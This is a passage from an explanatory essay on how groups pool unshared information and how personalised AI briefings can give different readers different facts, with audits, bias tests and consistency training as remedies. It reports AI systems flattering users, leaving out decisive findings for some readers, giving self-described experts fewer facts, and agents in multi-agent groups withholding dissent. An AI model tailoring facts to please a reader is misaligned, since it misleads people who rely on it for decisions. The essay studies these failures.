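The pattern in the table comes from *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), which tested whether groups pool information that only some members have. Students read about three candidates for student body president, then met in groups of four to choose one. Candidate A had eight strengths, and the other two had four each. When every member had read all the information, 83% of 18 groups chose A.

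In another 38 groups, each student read about all of A's weaknesses but only two of A's eight strengths. Each member got a different pair of strengths, so the group together had all eight. Only 18% of these groups chose A, even though the researchers had warned the students that their information might not be identical. In one version of the experiment, which made B look best to most members, support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. All seven groups that chose A included at least two people who had preferred A from the start.

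Probability is part of the explanation. If each of four people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that only one of them knows has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact that all four know has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴). Stasser and Titus add that people tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer. After the discussion, the students in these 38 groups remembered more of the winner's good points than before, although most of them had read those points in advance.

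Later experiments mostly confirmed the result. In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies and found that groups mentioned more shared facts than unshared ones, by about two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had full information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Groups that mentioned more of the unshared facts tended to make better decisions, with a correlation of 0.56. In the experiment reported in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups had a financial incentive to find the best option but still chose an inferior one most of the time.

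Pooling the facts may not be enough once people have made up their minds. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about job candidates, then the record of a discussion in which every fact came out. People whose partial information had pointed to the wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. This result is more pessimistic than that of the school merger experiment, in which the missing arguments brought one-sided readers back to the control group's rate. The school readers had missed one side's case, while the people judging job candidates had to notice that scattered details added up to a different answer.

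The order of a discussion also matters. In *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) had some groups exchange facts before preferences and others do the reverse. Of the groups that started with facts, 40% chose the best option, compared with 7% of those that started with preferences. Hearing conclusions early seems to have hindered these groups, whereas the people described by the agreement theorems learn from each other's conclusions.

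Opposing briefings may make the mayor and the opposition leader eager to mention what the other left out, but this might not improve their decisions. Nicholson and colleagues cite an experiment in which each member of a group had to argue for a different candidate. The members brought up more unshared facts, but their decisions were no better.

All these experiments are unusually difficult because the facts that everyone has favor the wrong choice. They can't show how often AI briefings would distribute facts this way. It could easily happen if every system treats the price and the upkeep as essential and fills the rest of the page with whatever seems to suit the reader. Every briefing would then contain the case against the barrier, with the case for it scattered among them.

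### Groups of AI agents

The councillors might let their assistants pool the facts by discussing the barrier among themselves. But groups of AI agents given hidden profiles fail in a similar way. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 models on 65 such tasks. A single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time, but groups of agents with the facts split between them were right only 30.1% of the time. People did somewhat better on three of the tasks, with 38.5% right after discussion, compared with 60.4% when they had all the facts from the start.

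The agents reasoned well enough once they had the facts. On 18 of the tasks, groups running GPT-4.1 were right 3.7% of the time in ordinary discussion and 92.6% of the time when the researchers made every agent reveal everything at the start. A milder procedure raised accuracy to 80%. In two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason the leading option might be wrong, and then the agents weighed the evidence and voted. Discussion improved accuracy by about 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven.

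Newer models still have trouble with dissent. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, compared what nine models said to the group with what they answered when asked privately. Their mathematical model starts with a group in which almost everyone is wrong. Let *c* be the chance that an agent in the minority repeats the majority's answer, and *a* the chance that an agent that does so also adopts that answer privately. Let γ measure how much more often open disagreement moves agents towards the right answer than away from it. The correct minority grows only if *c* is below

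c\* = γ / (γ + a).

For example, when γ is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, the group can recover if dissenters stay quiet less than about 55% of the time. In the experiments, discussion helped less the further a group was above its threshold. Agents spoke up more when instructed to answer honestly and less when instructed to value cohesion. Models that reason before they answer were quite willing to disagree, but they adopted the majority's answer more readily and tended to share only the evidence that supported their own position.

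AI groups don't deliberate exactly as human groups do. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compares the two on a logic puzzle in which they choose cards to test a rule. When only one member had picked a card at the start, human groups almost always brought it up early, but AI groups often never mentioned it.

In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) built a system that manages a conversation between agents. It asks the agent that has spoken least for new evidence, or the agent that disagrees most for an explanation. This made the agents more accurate, sometimes more so than agents that had all the evidence from the start.

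An AI facilitator can help groups make better decisions. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 138 groups of three strangers chose between job candidates in an online chat. Some groups had an AI facilitator that summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and argued against early agreement. It had no access to the candidates' ratings and could not know the right answer. With its help, 56.5% of groups agreed on the best candidate, compared with 32.6% without it.

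Córdova and colleagues also compared a facilitator that wrote to the whole group with one that wrote to each member privately. Groups made the same number of correct decisions with either version, but people preferred the shared one, and some complained that the private one gave each member different responses. Groups with the shared facilitator mentioned an average of 2.3 of the six unshared facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without help, so most of these facts still went unmentioned.

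### When like-minded people deliberate

The mayor's supporters may discuss the barrier mostly with each other. Suppose three of them have each read two favourable findings and the same unfavourable one, so each puts the chance that the barrier is worth building at 67%. Together they have all five of the study's favourable findings but only one of its five unfavourable ones. If they share everything they have read honestly, without any flattery or bullying, they should move to odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, although the full study supports only 50%.

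The result is an example of group polarisation, in which a group's average opinion moves further in the direction it already leaned. People may also shift their views because they want to fit in.

For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) brought together 63 Colorado citizens in small groups, some from mostly liberal Boulder and others from mostly conservative Colorado Springs. The groups discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. This widened the gap between the two cities, while members of the same group became more alike in their views. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that the change also appeared in people's anonymous answers, so they were not just trying to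 impress their neighbours.

In a Finnish experiment, by contrast, like-minded groups did not polarise. Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä, who reported the experiment in 2015, sorted people by their views on immigration and had some discuss it with like-minded people and others in mixed groups. All the groups had background information, a moderator and rules about giving reasons and respecting one another. People who opposed immigration became more favourable to it, even those who had talked only with other opponents.

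The Colorado groups had neither a moderator nor a balanced briefing, and the absence of either could explain the contrast. The studies also differed in country and subject. Sunstein (2000) had already noticed that groups in the political scientist James Fishkin's experiments do not systematically polarise, and he attributed this to a setting where organisers present materials on each issue.

A later experiment points to the rules and the moderator instead. Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Kimmo Grönlund had like-minded Finns discuss the position of the Swedish language in Finland. Opinions became more extreme in groups that talked freely, but not in groups with a facilitator and rules. The experiment had only about 70 participants and can't show what a balanced briefing would do on its own. But it suggests that a well-chaired party meeting might resist polarisation even if all the members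 had read similar AI briefings.

### Deliberative Polling

Fishkin's Deliberative Polling combines all these elements. The organisers survey a random sample of the public and invite them to an event, usually over a weekend. Everyone gets the same briefing, which experts and advocates from opposing sides have checked for balance. Participants discuss it in small groups with trained moderators and agree on questions for a panel of people with different views, who answer in front of everyone. Participants don't have to reach a consensus. At the end, they take the survey again.

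This removes most of the epistemic fragmentation among the participants. They all know what the others have been given, and when a panellist answers a question about flood risk, the answer becomes common knowledge in the room. But Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) point out in *Position* that the cost of venues, moderators and participant payments limits even well-funded events to a few hundred people.

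The best-known American example is "America in One Room". In September 2019, more than 500 registered voters met near Dallas for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. Colorado Politics (2026) reports that Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Many Republicans had worried that these immigrants paid no taxes and might commit crimes, and the discussions brought out evidence that they pay substantial taxes and have low crime rates. Fishkin and his colleague Larry Diamond also reported that the share of participants who thought American democracy was working well rose from 30% to 60%.

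A control group answered the same surveys without attending. Compared with that group, participants became much less divided by party in their policy views and felt warmer towards the other side. The event as a whole therefore had a large effect, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the briefing from the effects of the discussion, the panels or a weekend spent with friendly strangers.

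An earlier Deliberative Poll partly separated the effects of briefing and discussion. In and around New Haven, Connecticut, Cynthia Farrar, Fishkin and their colleagues had participants discuss two local issues and randomised which came first. Halfway through, everyone had received the briefing on both issues but had formally discussed only one. Discussion had a large effect on opinions about sharing tax revenue between towns, which few people had thought about before, but only a slight effect on opinions about expanding the airport, which local people had long argued about. A flood barrier that has just reached the council is probably more like the tax question.

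A study of a citizens' jury in Australia suggests otherwise. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer followed jurors as they considered the future of a road through a rainforest, and found that their views changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal discussion that followed. The study covered one small group and had no control group, so it is weaker evidence than the New Haven experiment.

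Neither study shows whether it matters that everyone gets the same briefing. To test that, organisers could give some small groups one common briefing and give each member of the other groups a separate AI briefing on the same evidence, while keeping the moderators, rules and panel the same. No published Deliberative Poll seems to have done this. The good results show that people with a common briefing can deliberate well, but they don't rule out that people with different briefings can too.

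### What a group gains from knowing different things

A common briefing also has a cost, because any mistake in it reaches everyone. In the example of Condorcet's jury theorem, 101 independent voters who were each right 60% of the time produced a correct majority about 98% of the time. That figure comes from adding up the chances of every result with at least 51 correct votes:

P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, added up from k = 51 to k = 101,

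where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of 101. If all 101 copy one source that is right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 60% of the time too.

Even a small minority of copiers can remove most of the benefit. If 21 of the voters copy one chatbot that is right 60% of the time and the other 80 judge for themselves, the majority is right about 71% of the time. When the chatbot is wrong, its 21 users all vote the wrong way, and the others seldom outvote them. With 41 copiers, the figure falls to about 60%.

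The problem remains even with a better chatbot. If everyone copied a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, each voter would be much better informed than before, but the majority would be right 90% of the time instead of 98%. Voters would have good reason to trust the chatbot, and none of them would notice that the group had become less accurate.

However, independence doesn't help a group whose members are each likely to be wrong. If each voter has a 40% chance of being right, the same calculation gives the majority a 2% chance. The three councillors in the hidden profile are in a similar position, because the findings they share lead them all to the same wrong vote.

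Several recent studies suggest that AI systems make people's work and mistakes more alike. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated, even when different companies had built them. Two councillors who use rival chatbots may therefore be getting advice that is less independent than they think.

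In a 2025 experiment by Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha, 118 people in India and the United States wrote short texts with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'. AI systems that draft common statements for a group can have a related effect. In one experiment with such a system, participants' views tended to shift towards the majority, as Sharoff (2026) notes in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*.

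These findings concern test questions, writing style and group statements, so they don't show that people who ask the same chatbot about politics end up with the same false beliefs. But they make it unsafe to assume that many separate briefings produce many independent judgements. Enríquez and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to treat related sources as independent and become overconfident as a result. If three residents tell a council meeting that the barrier will cost €55 million, they sound like three independent sources, even if they all got the figure from one chatbot.

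The councillors have to know how their pages differ before they can benefit from the differences. The students in 1985 had a general warning, and it wasn't enough. Knowing who has which information seems to help more. Nicholson and colleagues list this among the few measures that have improved both the exchange of facts and the final decision, and *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) cites similar findings on how teams coordinate. If the council knew that only the third councillor had read F6 and F7, somebody would probably ask about them.

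The councillors also have to share their facts before they commit to a position. Sharing information can make their judgments less independent, because they may influence each other as they talk. They could pool what they know and keep some independence by writing down their own estimates before the meeting, going through the findings before anyone announces a position, and then voting by secret ballot. The experiments support discussing facts before preferences, but none tested the whole sequence.

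Changing the order of discussion cannot restore independence if the pages share a flaw. If all three AI systems misread the same table in the consultant's study, each councillor will see the same wrong number on the other two pages and become more confident in it. At least one person in the room needs to have read the study itself or looked at the river.

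## Testing and training AI systems to give everyone the same facts

Councillors who have read different pages can try to piece the study together in a meeting, but most groups in the hidden-profile experiments failed at this. Developers could instead try to make AI systems give every reader the same facts. They would need a rule about what may differ between two briefings and a way to check whether a system follows it.

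### What may vary and what may not

A workable rule is that two readers who face the same decision should get the same claims, the same stated confidence in each claim, and the same findings that could reasonably turn a reader against the option the page favours. The tone, order and level of detail can depend on the reader. Enríquez and colleagues use the term invariance for a change to the input that should leave a model's output the same, and they treat sycophancy as a failure of invariance because a hint about the user's views changes the answer. In the flood-barrier town, a tester could replace the mayor's stored memories with the opposition leader's while keeping the question and the study the same. The page's claims should then stay the same, even if its wording changes.

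Gârbacea would instead let style, tone and emphasis vary by user, but keep factual accuracy and safety-critical information the same for everyone. This seems too loose for a briefing. The mayor's page leaves out the 60 homes but is accurate, so it would probably pass.

Even the order of facts can change a reader's impression. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* that "the speech was popular but controversial" leaves a different impression from the same two facts in reverse. The rule allows the mayor's page to end on the protected homes and the opposition leader's to end on the debt, but the two readers may still come away with different impressions.

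Telling an omission from ordinary brevity is harder. Suppose the mayor's page says that the barrier would raise the water "slightly" near 60 homes, and the resident's page says "by ten centimetres". The missing figure matters because ten centimetres can decide whether the water stops at the doorstep or enters the living room. Or suppose one page gives the consultant's full range for the future flood risk and another says only that the risk will probably double. The two pages differ in stated confidence as well as in length. "Will probably double, though the estimate is very uncertain" would be nearly as short and would pass the test.

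One way to decide is to put the missing finding back and ask whether a reasonable reader might now vote differently. This test works for the 60 homes but not for the ten equally strong findings in the earlier example, because each moves the odds by the same amount and a one-page briefing has room for only five. The rule would then require both readers to get the same five findings but wouldn't specify which five.

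The rule has to require decisive counter-evidence as well as identical claims. A system that left the opposite bank out of everyone's page would treat all its readers alike and still mislead the whole town.

### Measuring a breach with a paired audit

In a paired audit, auditors pose as two different users, ask an AI system the same question, and compare the answers. To check the rule, they have to compare claims instead of scoring each answer's overall slant. They split every answer into claims, match the claims that mean the same thing, and list what each user's answer leaves out. Like the Princeton auditors, they also repeat the question for each user to measure how much the answers vary by chance.

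Suppose an auditor asks for a briefing on the barrier twice from the mayor's account and twice from the opposition leader's.

| Finding | Mayor, run 1 | Mayor, run 2 | Opposition leader, run 1 | Opposition leader, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €40 million price | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| €500,000 yearly upkeep | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 900 homes protected | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2% yearly flood risk | yes | yes | yes | no |
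| Risk may double by 2050 | yes | no | no | no |
| 60 homes across the river | no | no | yes | yes |

If the auditor had run the question only once for each user, the two pages would have differed on four of the six findings. But the mayor's two pages differ from each other on two findings, and so do the opposition leader's. The four possible comparisons between the mayor and the opposition leader give differences of 4, 4, 2 and 2, an average of 3. The effect of who is asking is therefore

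average difference between users − average difference between repeats = 3 − 2 = 1 finding.

The table also shows that the 60 homes are the finding that differs by user. They are missing from both of the mayor's pages and present on both of the opposition leader's. Each of the other five findings differs between the users by no more than chance would produce.

Two runs for each user are too few for a real audit. If a system mentioned the 60 homes in half its runs, regardless of the user, it would produce such a clean split one time in eight. With ten runs for each user, a split that clean would happen by chance about once in 500,000 audits.

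Testers should compare the pages' confidence in a similar way. Judges could estimate, as a percentage, how likely each page makes the doubling of the risk sound. If the mayor's pages averaged 90% and the engineer's 65%, and pages generated repeatedly for the same user differed by 5 points, then about 20 points of the 25-point gap would be due to the AI tailoring its wording to the reader.

Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues ran a similar audit of medical advice in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026). Posing as twelve invented users, they asked six AI models four questions about quitting smoking, five times each, and recorded which of seven kinds of facts each answer contained. Every model named prescription medicines less often to 16-year-olds than to adults. GPT-5.5 named them in 22% of its answers to the 16-year-olds and 88% of those to the 40-year-olds.

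In five of the six models, users who described themselves as experts got fewer facts than novices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave novices an average of 4.17 of the seven kinds of fact and experts 2.74. In one example, a lung doctor who smoked got only two. The invented experts also differed from the novices in their jobs and smoking histories, so we can't tell from the audit whether claiming expertise was the cause. If it was, the town's chief engineer could get a page with fewer facts than the resident's, even though she is the person most likely to notice what is missing.

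The audit also shows how easily claim matching can go wrong. Yousefi and colleagues searched for keywords, so an answer that warned a pregnant woman against a drug counted the same as one that recommended it. An auditor who searched for "60 homes" would count "the barrier endangers 60 homes" and "fears about 60 homes are exaggerated" as the same claim.

Newer designs compare meanings instead. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes a tool that would extract every claim a careful reader could attribute to an answer, and "flip tests" that would change only the user's apparent views. The benchmark *ConsistencyAI* (2025) compares the factual claims models make to different demographic groups, regardless of accuracy.

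### What developers test themselves

The two companies' published tests look at something slightly different. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic had five versions, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A model, GPT-5 thinking, then scored the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 for five kinds of bias:

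- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing to discuss a political question without good reason

OpenAI's principle, which is close to the invariance rule, is that objectivity should not depend on the slant of the question. A model may mirror the user's tone but must keep its "reasoning, coverage, and factual grounding" neutral. OpenAI's models came close to this on neutral and mildly slanted questions. Charged questions produced moderate bias, and charged liberal ones had the largest effect. Bias scores reached 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

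OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The rate among political answers must be higher, because most conversations aren't about politics. If 5% of answers were political, the lower figure from the two collections of logs mentioned earlier, at most one political answer in 500 would show signs of bias. That is still very low, but the grader read one answer at a time, so its scores, like the Princeton slant scores, don't measure whether two users got the same facts.

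Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests, with each pair addressing the same topic from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each model had engaged equally well with both requests in a pair. The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

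A model can score highly and still give two users different facts. If the mayor asks for an essay in favour of the barrier and the opposition leader asks for one against it, a model that writes two equally strong essays is perfectly even-handed, even if the essays share no findings. Anthropic's separate measure of how often answers acknowledge opposing views is more relevant. The highest score on that measure was 46%, for Opus 4.1, though many of the requests were for persuasive essays or jokes, where a user may not want the other side.

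Results also depend heavily on the definition of bias. Phan and colleagues asked models to praise or criticise matching subjects from the left and the right, then scored how evenly the models framed each pair. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write a similar one of Islam. None of the leading models scored above 47.4%. The study tested newer models with different questions, so this figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's, but a buyer who saw only one of the tests would get a very different impression depending on which it was.

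As graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the pairs of answers they both checked for even-handedness, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Agreement doesn't prove that the grades are right. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

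Neither company's test covers stored memory. Anthropic's covers only single answers to short prompts, mostly about US politics, and OpenAI's leaves out web search. They would miss the small tilt that memory produced in the Princeton audit, and the much larger changes that simulated users got by arguing with chatbots. Anthropic also notes that organisations building their own tools on Claude can configure it to reflect their own values. A town hall's assistant may behave quite differently from the version the company tested.

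### What the companies' guidelines say

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the document now follows five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about.

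KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that, under the Model Spec's new section on context, models should not use a memory "merely because it is available" or treat a single request as a lasting preference. Users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. If they ask how the model used their context, it should tell them fully and correctly. The mayor could therefore ask ChatGPT whether his history affected the page, but the answer may not be reliable, because OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

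Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that users can still explicitly override the principles the Model Spec places at user level. A mayor who asks for a one-sided briefing may therefore get one.

Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which Anthropic published in January 2026. Under the constitution, Claude should not create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing, which comes close to a ban on paltering. On contested political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and use neutral terms, but it should avoid false balance where the evidence is clear.

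These rules mostly concern what one person gets from one answer, so a system could follow all of them and still give the mayor and the opposition leader different findings.

### Training for consistent answers

Developers can use consistency training to teach a model to ignore cues that shouldn't matter. The model first answers a plain question. The developers then add a cue, such as a hint about what the user believes, and train the model to give its original answer to the altered question. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja, 2025) tested two versions of this on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One matched the model's written answers, and the other matched its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Both reduced sycophancy by about the same amount.

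The method uses the model's own plain answer as the target, so it doesn't need a list of correct answers and takes little work to keep up to date. But it also copies the plain answer's faults. If the model leaves out the 60 homes when it has no information about the reader, the training will teach it to leave them out for everybody.

The training may also make a model ignore cues it should use, a problem described in the title of *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026). If the engineer says that the river gauge was broken in March, a model that has learned to disregard what users say might keep using the March figures. Enríquez and colleagues also cite experiments in which consistency training increased sycophancy in models built to study it.

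Phan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, to treat left-wing and right-wing subjects alike. Rewarding only balance would have encouraged the model to hedge or refuse, because two empty answers are perfectly balanced, and rewarding only helpfulness would have encouraged it to adopt whatever stance the question suggested. They therefore rewarded helpfulness on one set of questions, and on another set multiplied a balance score by a helpfulness score, so that a useless answer got no reward even if it was balanced. The model's score for even framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. Nobody has shown that this training also makes the model treat different users alike.

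### Instructions and memory settings

Telling a model to be accurate takes almost no effort, but the experiment on conspiracy theories showed that the instruction prevents false claims much better than it prevents the selective use of true ones.

Developers could also switch memory off for civic questions. The Princeton audit, the only direct test of this, suggests it would remove only a small tilt on average. The case for switching it off may be stronger for factual questions in general. In a simulation reported in *When Personalization Misleads* (2026), AI models playing users learned facts less accurately from a personalised model than from one without any user history. The learners were not real people, so the size of the effect for the mayor is unknown.

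Turning memory off for civic questions also removes useful context. A resident who has told the system where she lives wants it to mention her street. The developer also has to decide which questions are civic, and a request to explain a study of a flood barrier could look like an engineering question. A milder option is to keep memory on and reduce its influence only when it distorts the facts. *When Personalization Misleads* proposes a detector that looks for signs of this distortion in the model's internal activations.

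### A fixed core with a tailored layer

The most direct approach is to give everyone the same core of facts and tailor only what surrounds it. For the barrier, the core could read:

> The barrier would cost €40 million to build and €500,000 a year to maintain. It would protect 900 homes in the old town, where the chance of a flood is now 2% a year. That chance will probably double by 2050, but it could stay almost the same or more than triple. In a severe flood, the barrier would raise the water by about ten centimetres near 60 homes on the opposite bank.

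This takes about 70 words, so there is room to include the opposite bank. The rest of the mayor's page could cover the budget, and the resident's could cover her street. A study with sixty findings would be much harder to compress.

In their smoking audit, Yousefi and colleagues gave each model a short standing instruction with a "factual floor", a list of facts that every user should get when relevant, and left the model free to choose its tone, vocabulary and framing. With the instruction, the gap between age groups in how often a model named prescription medicines fell from 32–67 percentage points to 10 or less in every model. The gap between novices and experts narrowed in only three of the five models that had one.

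The side effects differed between models. Claude Sonnet's answers grew from about 200 words to 350 and contained more facts. Grok 4.3's shrank from about 620 words to 300, and the share that mentioned health risks fell from 83% to 63%, although the instruction called for them. Grok's answers became more alike across users partly because all users got less information. A town that used such an instruction would have to retest it after every change of model.

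The floor was also wrong for some users. The medicines are not approved for helping teenagers quit, so using the same list for everyone could lead a model to give unsuitable advice. Yousefi and colleagues conclude that the facts should be the same only for people to whom the same guidance applies. Their instruction already made an exception for pregnancy. Political briefings need fewer such exceptions because everyone who votes on the barrier faces the same decision.

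A stricter design would have people write and check the core once, then insert it word for word into every briefing, so that the model couldn't drop or soften anything. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on a political question. Readers might skip the core, as they skip standard warnings, and the tailored layer could undermine it. For example, the mayor and the resident might receive the same facts but form different beliefs if the mayor's page follows the core with three paragraphs on why the risk to the opposite bank is small.

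### Who would decide the core facts?

Yousefi and colleagues chose smoking partly because medicine has official panels that review the evidence. The town has the consultant's study. National politics often has neither a panel nor a study, and whoever writes the core facts can leave something out of everyone's briefing at once. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues against concentrating control of AI in the hands of a few. If a handful of companies wrote the core facts on immigration or taxes for hundreds of millions of people, they would have that kind of control, and a government that wrote them could have even more.

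Asking users which answers seem neutral is not enough to judge an AI system. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models. But Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, warns that users may see a wrong answer as neutral or a correct one as slanted, and that a neutral stance can favour the status quo.

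Deciding which facts matter most is less of a problem for audits than for fixed cores. An auditor can show that the mayor and the opposition leader got different facts without making that judgement. Someone has to make it only if the aim is to guarantee that the facts they both get are good enough. Gârbacea suggests making it through open procedures that people can challenge, as legal systems do when citizens disagree about values. In the town, the council could publish a draft core and let both sides propose additions before any AI system used it.

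### When everyone gets the same mistake

A fixed core of facts could give everyone the same mistake. As the jury-theorem examples showed, a shared mistake can decide a vote, while independent ones tend to cancel out.

However, a shared page has many more people checking it. If 20 readers know the subject and each has an independent 20% chance of noticing an error, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. A private briefing with the same error might have only one reader, who knows nothing about rivers. The advantage of more readers applies mostly to false statements, since even an expert can overlook an omitted finding. It also depends on somebody correcting the core quickly and telling the people who have already read it.

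Uniform AI output may also affect how people express opinions. Gârbacea cites research in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. She therefore proposes limiting personalisation and requiring systems to show users a range of views. Giving everyone the same core facts is compatible with this proposal as long as the tailored part of each briefing can still include arguments for a position.

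### Would people use such a system?

People who dislike the core can switch to a chatbot that flatters them, and the studies of sycophancy suggest that many would enjoy it. The study Harrison describes is more encouraging. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, people found the answers less biased and higher in quality, and said they were more likely to use the model. But neither version of the answers was tailored to the reader, so the study can't show that people would choose a neutral answer over one that agreed with them. What people say in a survey may also differ from what they do after months of using a chatbot that agrees with them.

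Hall also mentions that companies could offer models with different political views. No single company would then seem to dictate values to everyone, but people might hear only what they already believe. This could be less harmful if rival models shared a fixed core and differed only in their arguments. There is no sign so far that companies would agree on such a core.

Public bodies have more control than the market because they choose the tools their staff use. Before buying an assistant, the council could create test accounts for an imaginary mayor and an imaginary opposition leader, use each to request ten briefings on a past decision, and compare the claims. The council would learn whether its own system was giving the two different facts, though the real mayor could still ask his own chatbot for a second opinion at home. It would have to repeat the test after each update.

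## Shared briefings, joint fact-finding and disclosure between parties

A council can test its own assistant, but it has no say over the chatbot that the opposition leader uses at home, nor does one government over another's. The parties can still change how they use their briefings. They can agree on the facts before they bargain, leave the fact-finding to a body that serves both sides, read each other's briefings, or use one AI system as an intermediary. Some of these arrangements are much older than chatbots, so there is a record of how they work among people who distrust each other.

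### Agreeing on the facts before bargaining

In joint fact-finding, opposing parties commission and check one body of evidence together. In the flood-barrier town, the mayor, the opposition leader and the resident would first list the questions that matter, such as how much the barrier would raise the water across the river. They would choose an expert whom all three accept, and agree on the data, the method and the treatment of uncertainty before anyone saw a result. They would then comment on drafts, and would start bargaining only after the final report, which would list whatever they still disputed.

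The order limits self-serving bias, because neither side can yet tell which method would favour it. The procedure also repairs several links of the chain, since one study replaces two selections, each side knows that the other has it, and both have accepted a test for disputed claims. But the mayor can still ask his own chatbot to summarise the joint report, which could bring the selection back.

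Two treaty negotiations show how opponents came to accept one model. In the 1970s, about 150 countries were negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and disagreed about what companies should pay to mine metals from the deep seabed, which nobody had done commercially. Developing countries tended to expect large profits, while the industrial countries got most of their figures from mining companies, which stressed the risks. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had built a computer model of a mining project that calculated a company's yearly return under any payment scheme.

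Roger Fisher and William Ury describe the effect in *Getting to Yes*. India, speaking for developing countries, had proposed an initial fee of $60 million per site, and the United States wanted none. The model showed that this fee, due five years before any revenue, would make mining almost impossible. For example, a company that needs a 15% yearly return would have to earn back about $121 million (60 × 1.15⁵). The model also showed that a project could bear some initial fee, which the American delegates had not learned from the companies. Both sides changed their positions.

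James Sebenius, a member of the US delegation, later wrote an account of how the model won acceptance. The MIT team worked outside the conference, and its results suited neither side. Quaker and Methodist groups arranged informal seminars where delegates could question the team. Delegates could also change position after seeing the model's results without giving in to an opponent.

The 1982 treaty text let companies choose a scheme in which the share of profits they paid rose with their return. Countries could therefore sign the same formula even if they disagreed about how rich the mines would be. The forecasts behind it were inaccurate. Metal prices fell in the 1980s, commercial mining did not begin, and a 1994 agreement set aside most of the payment scheme. Parties that rely on the same model can all be wrong together, though tying payments to actual profits limited the damage in this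 case.

The second case is about acid rain. Sulphur from British and central European power stations was falling on Scandinavian lakes, and in 1985 a group of governments agreed that each would cut its emissions by 30%, regardless of where the sulphur landed. For the next treaty, signed in Oslo in 1994, they used RAINS, a model from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. If Eᵢ is country *i*'s emissions and tᵢⱼ is the fraction that lands in area *j*, the sulphur falling there from all the countries is

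Dⱼ = Σ tᵢⱼ × Eᵢ, added up over all countries *i*.

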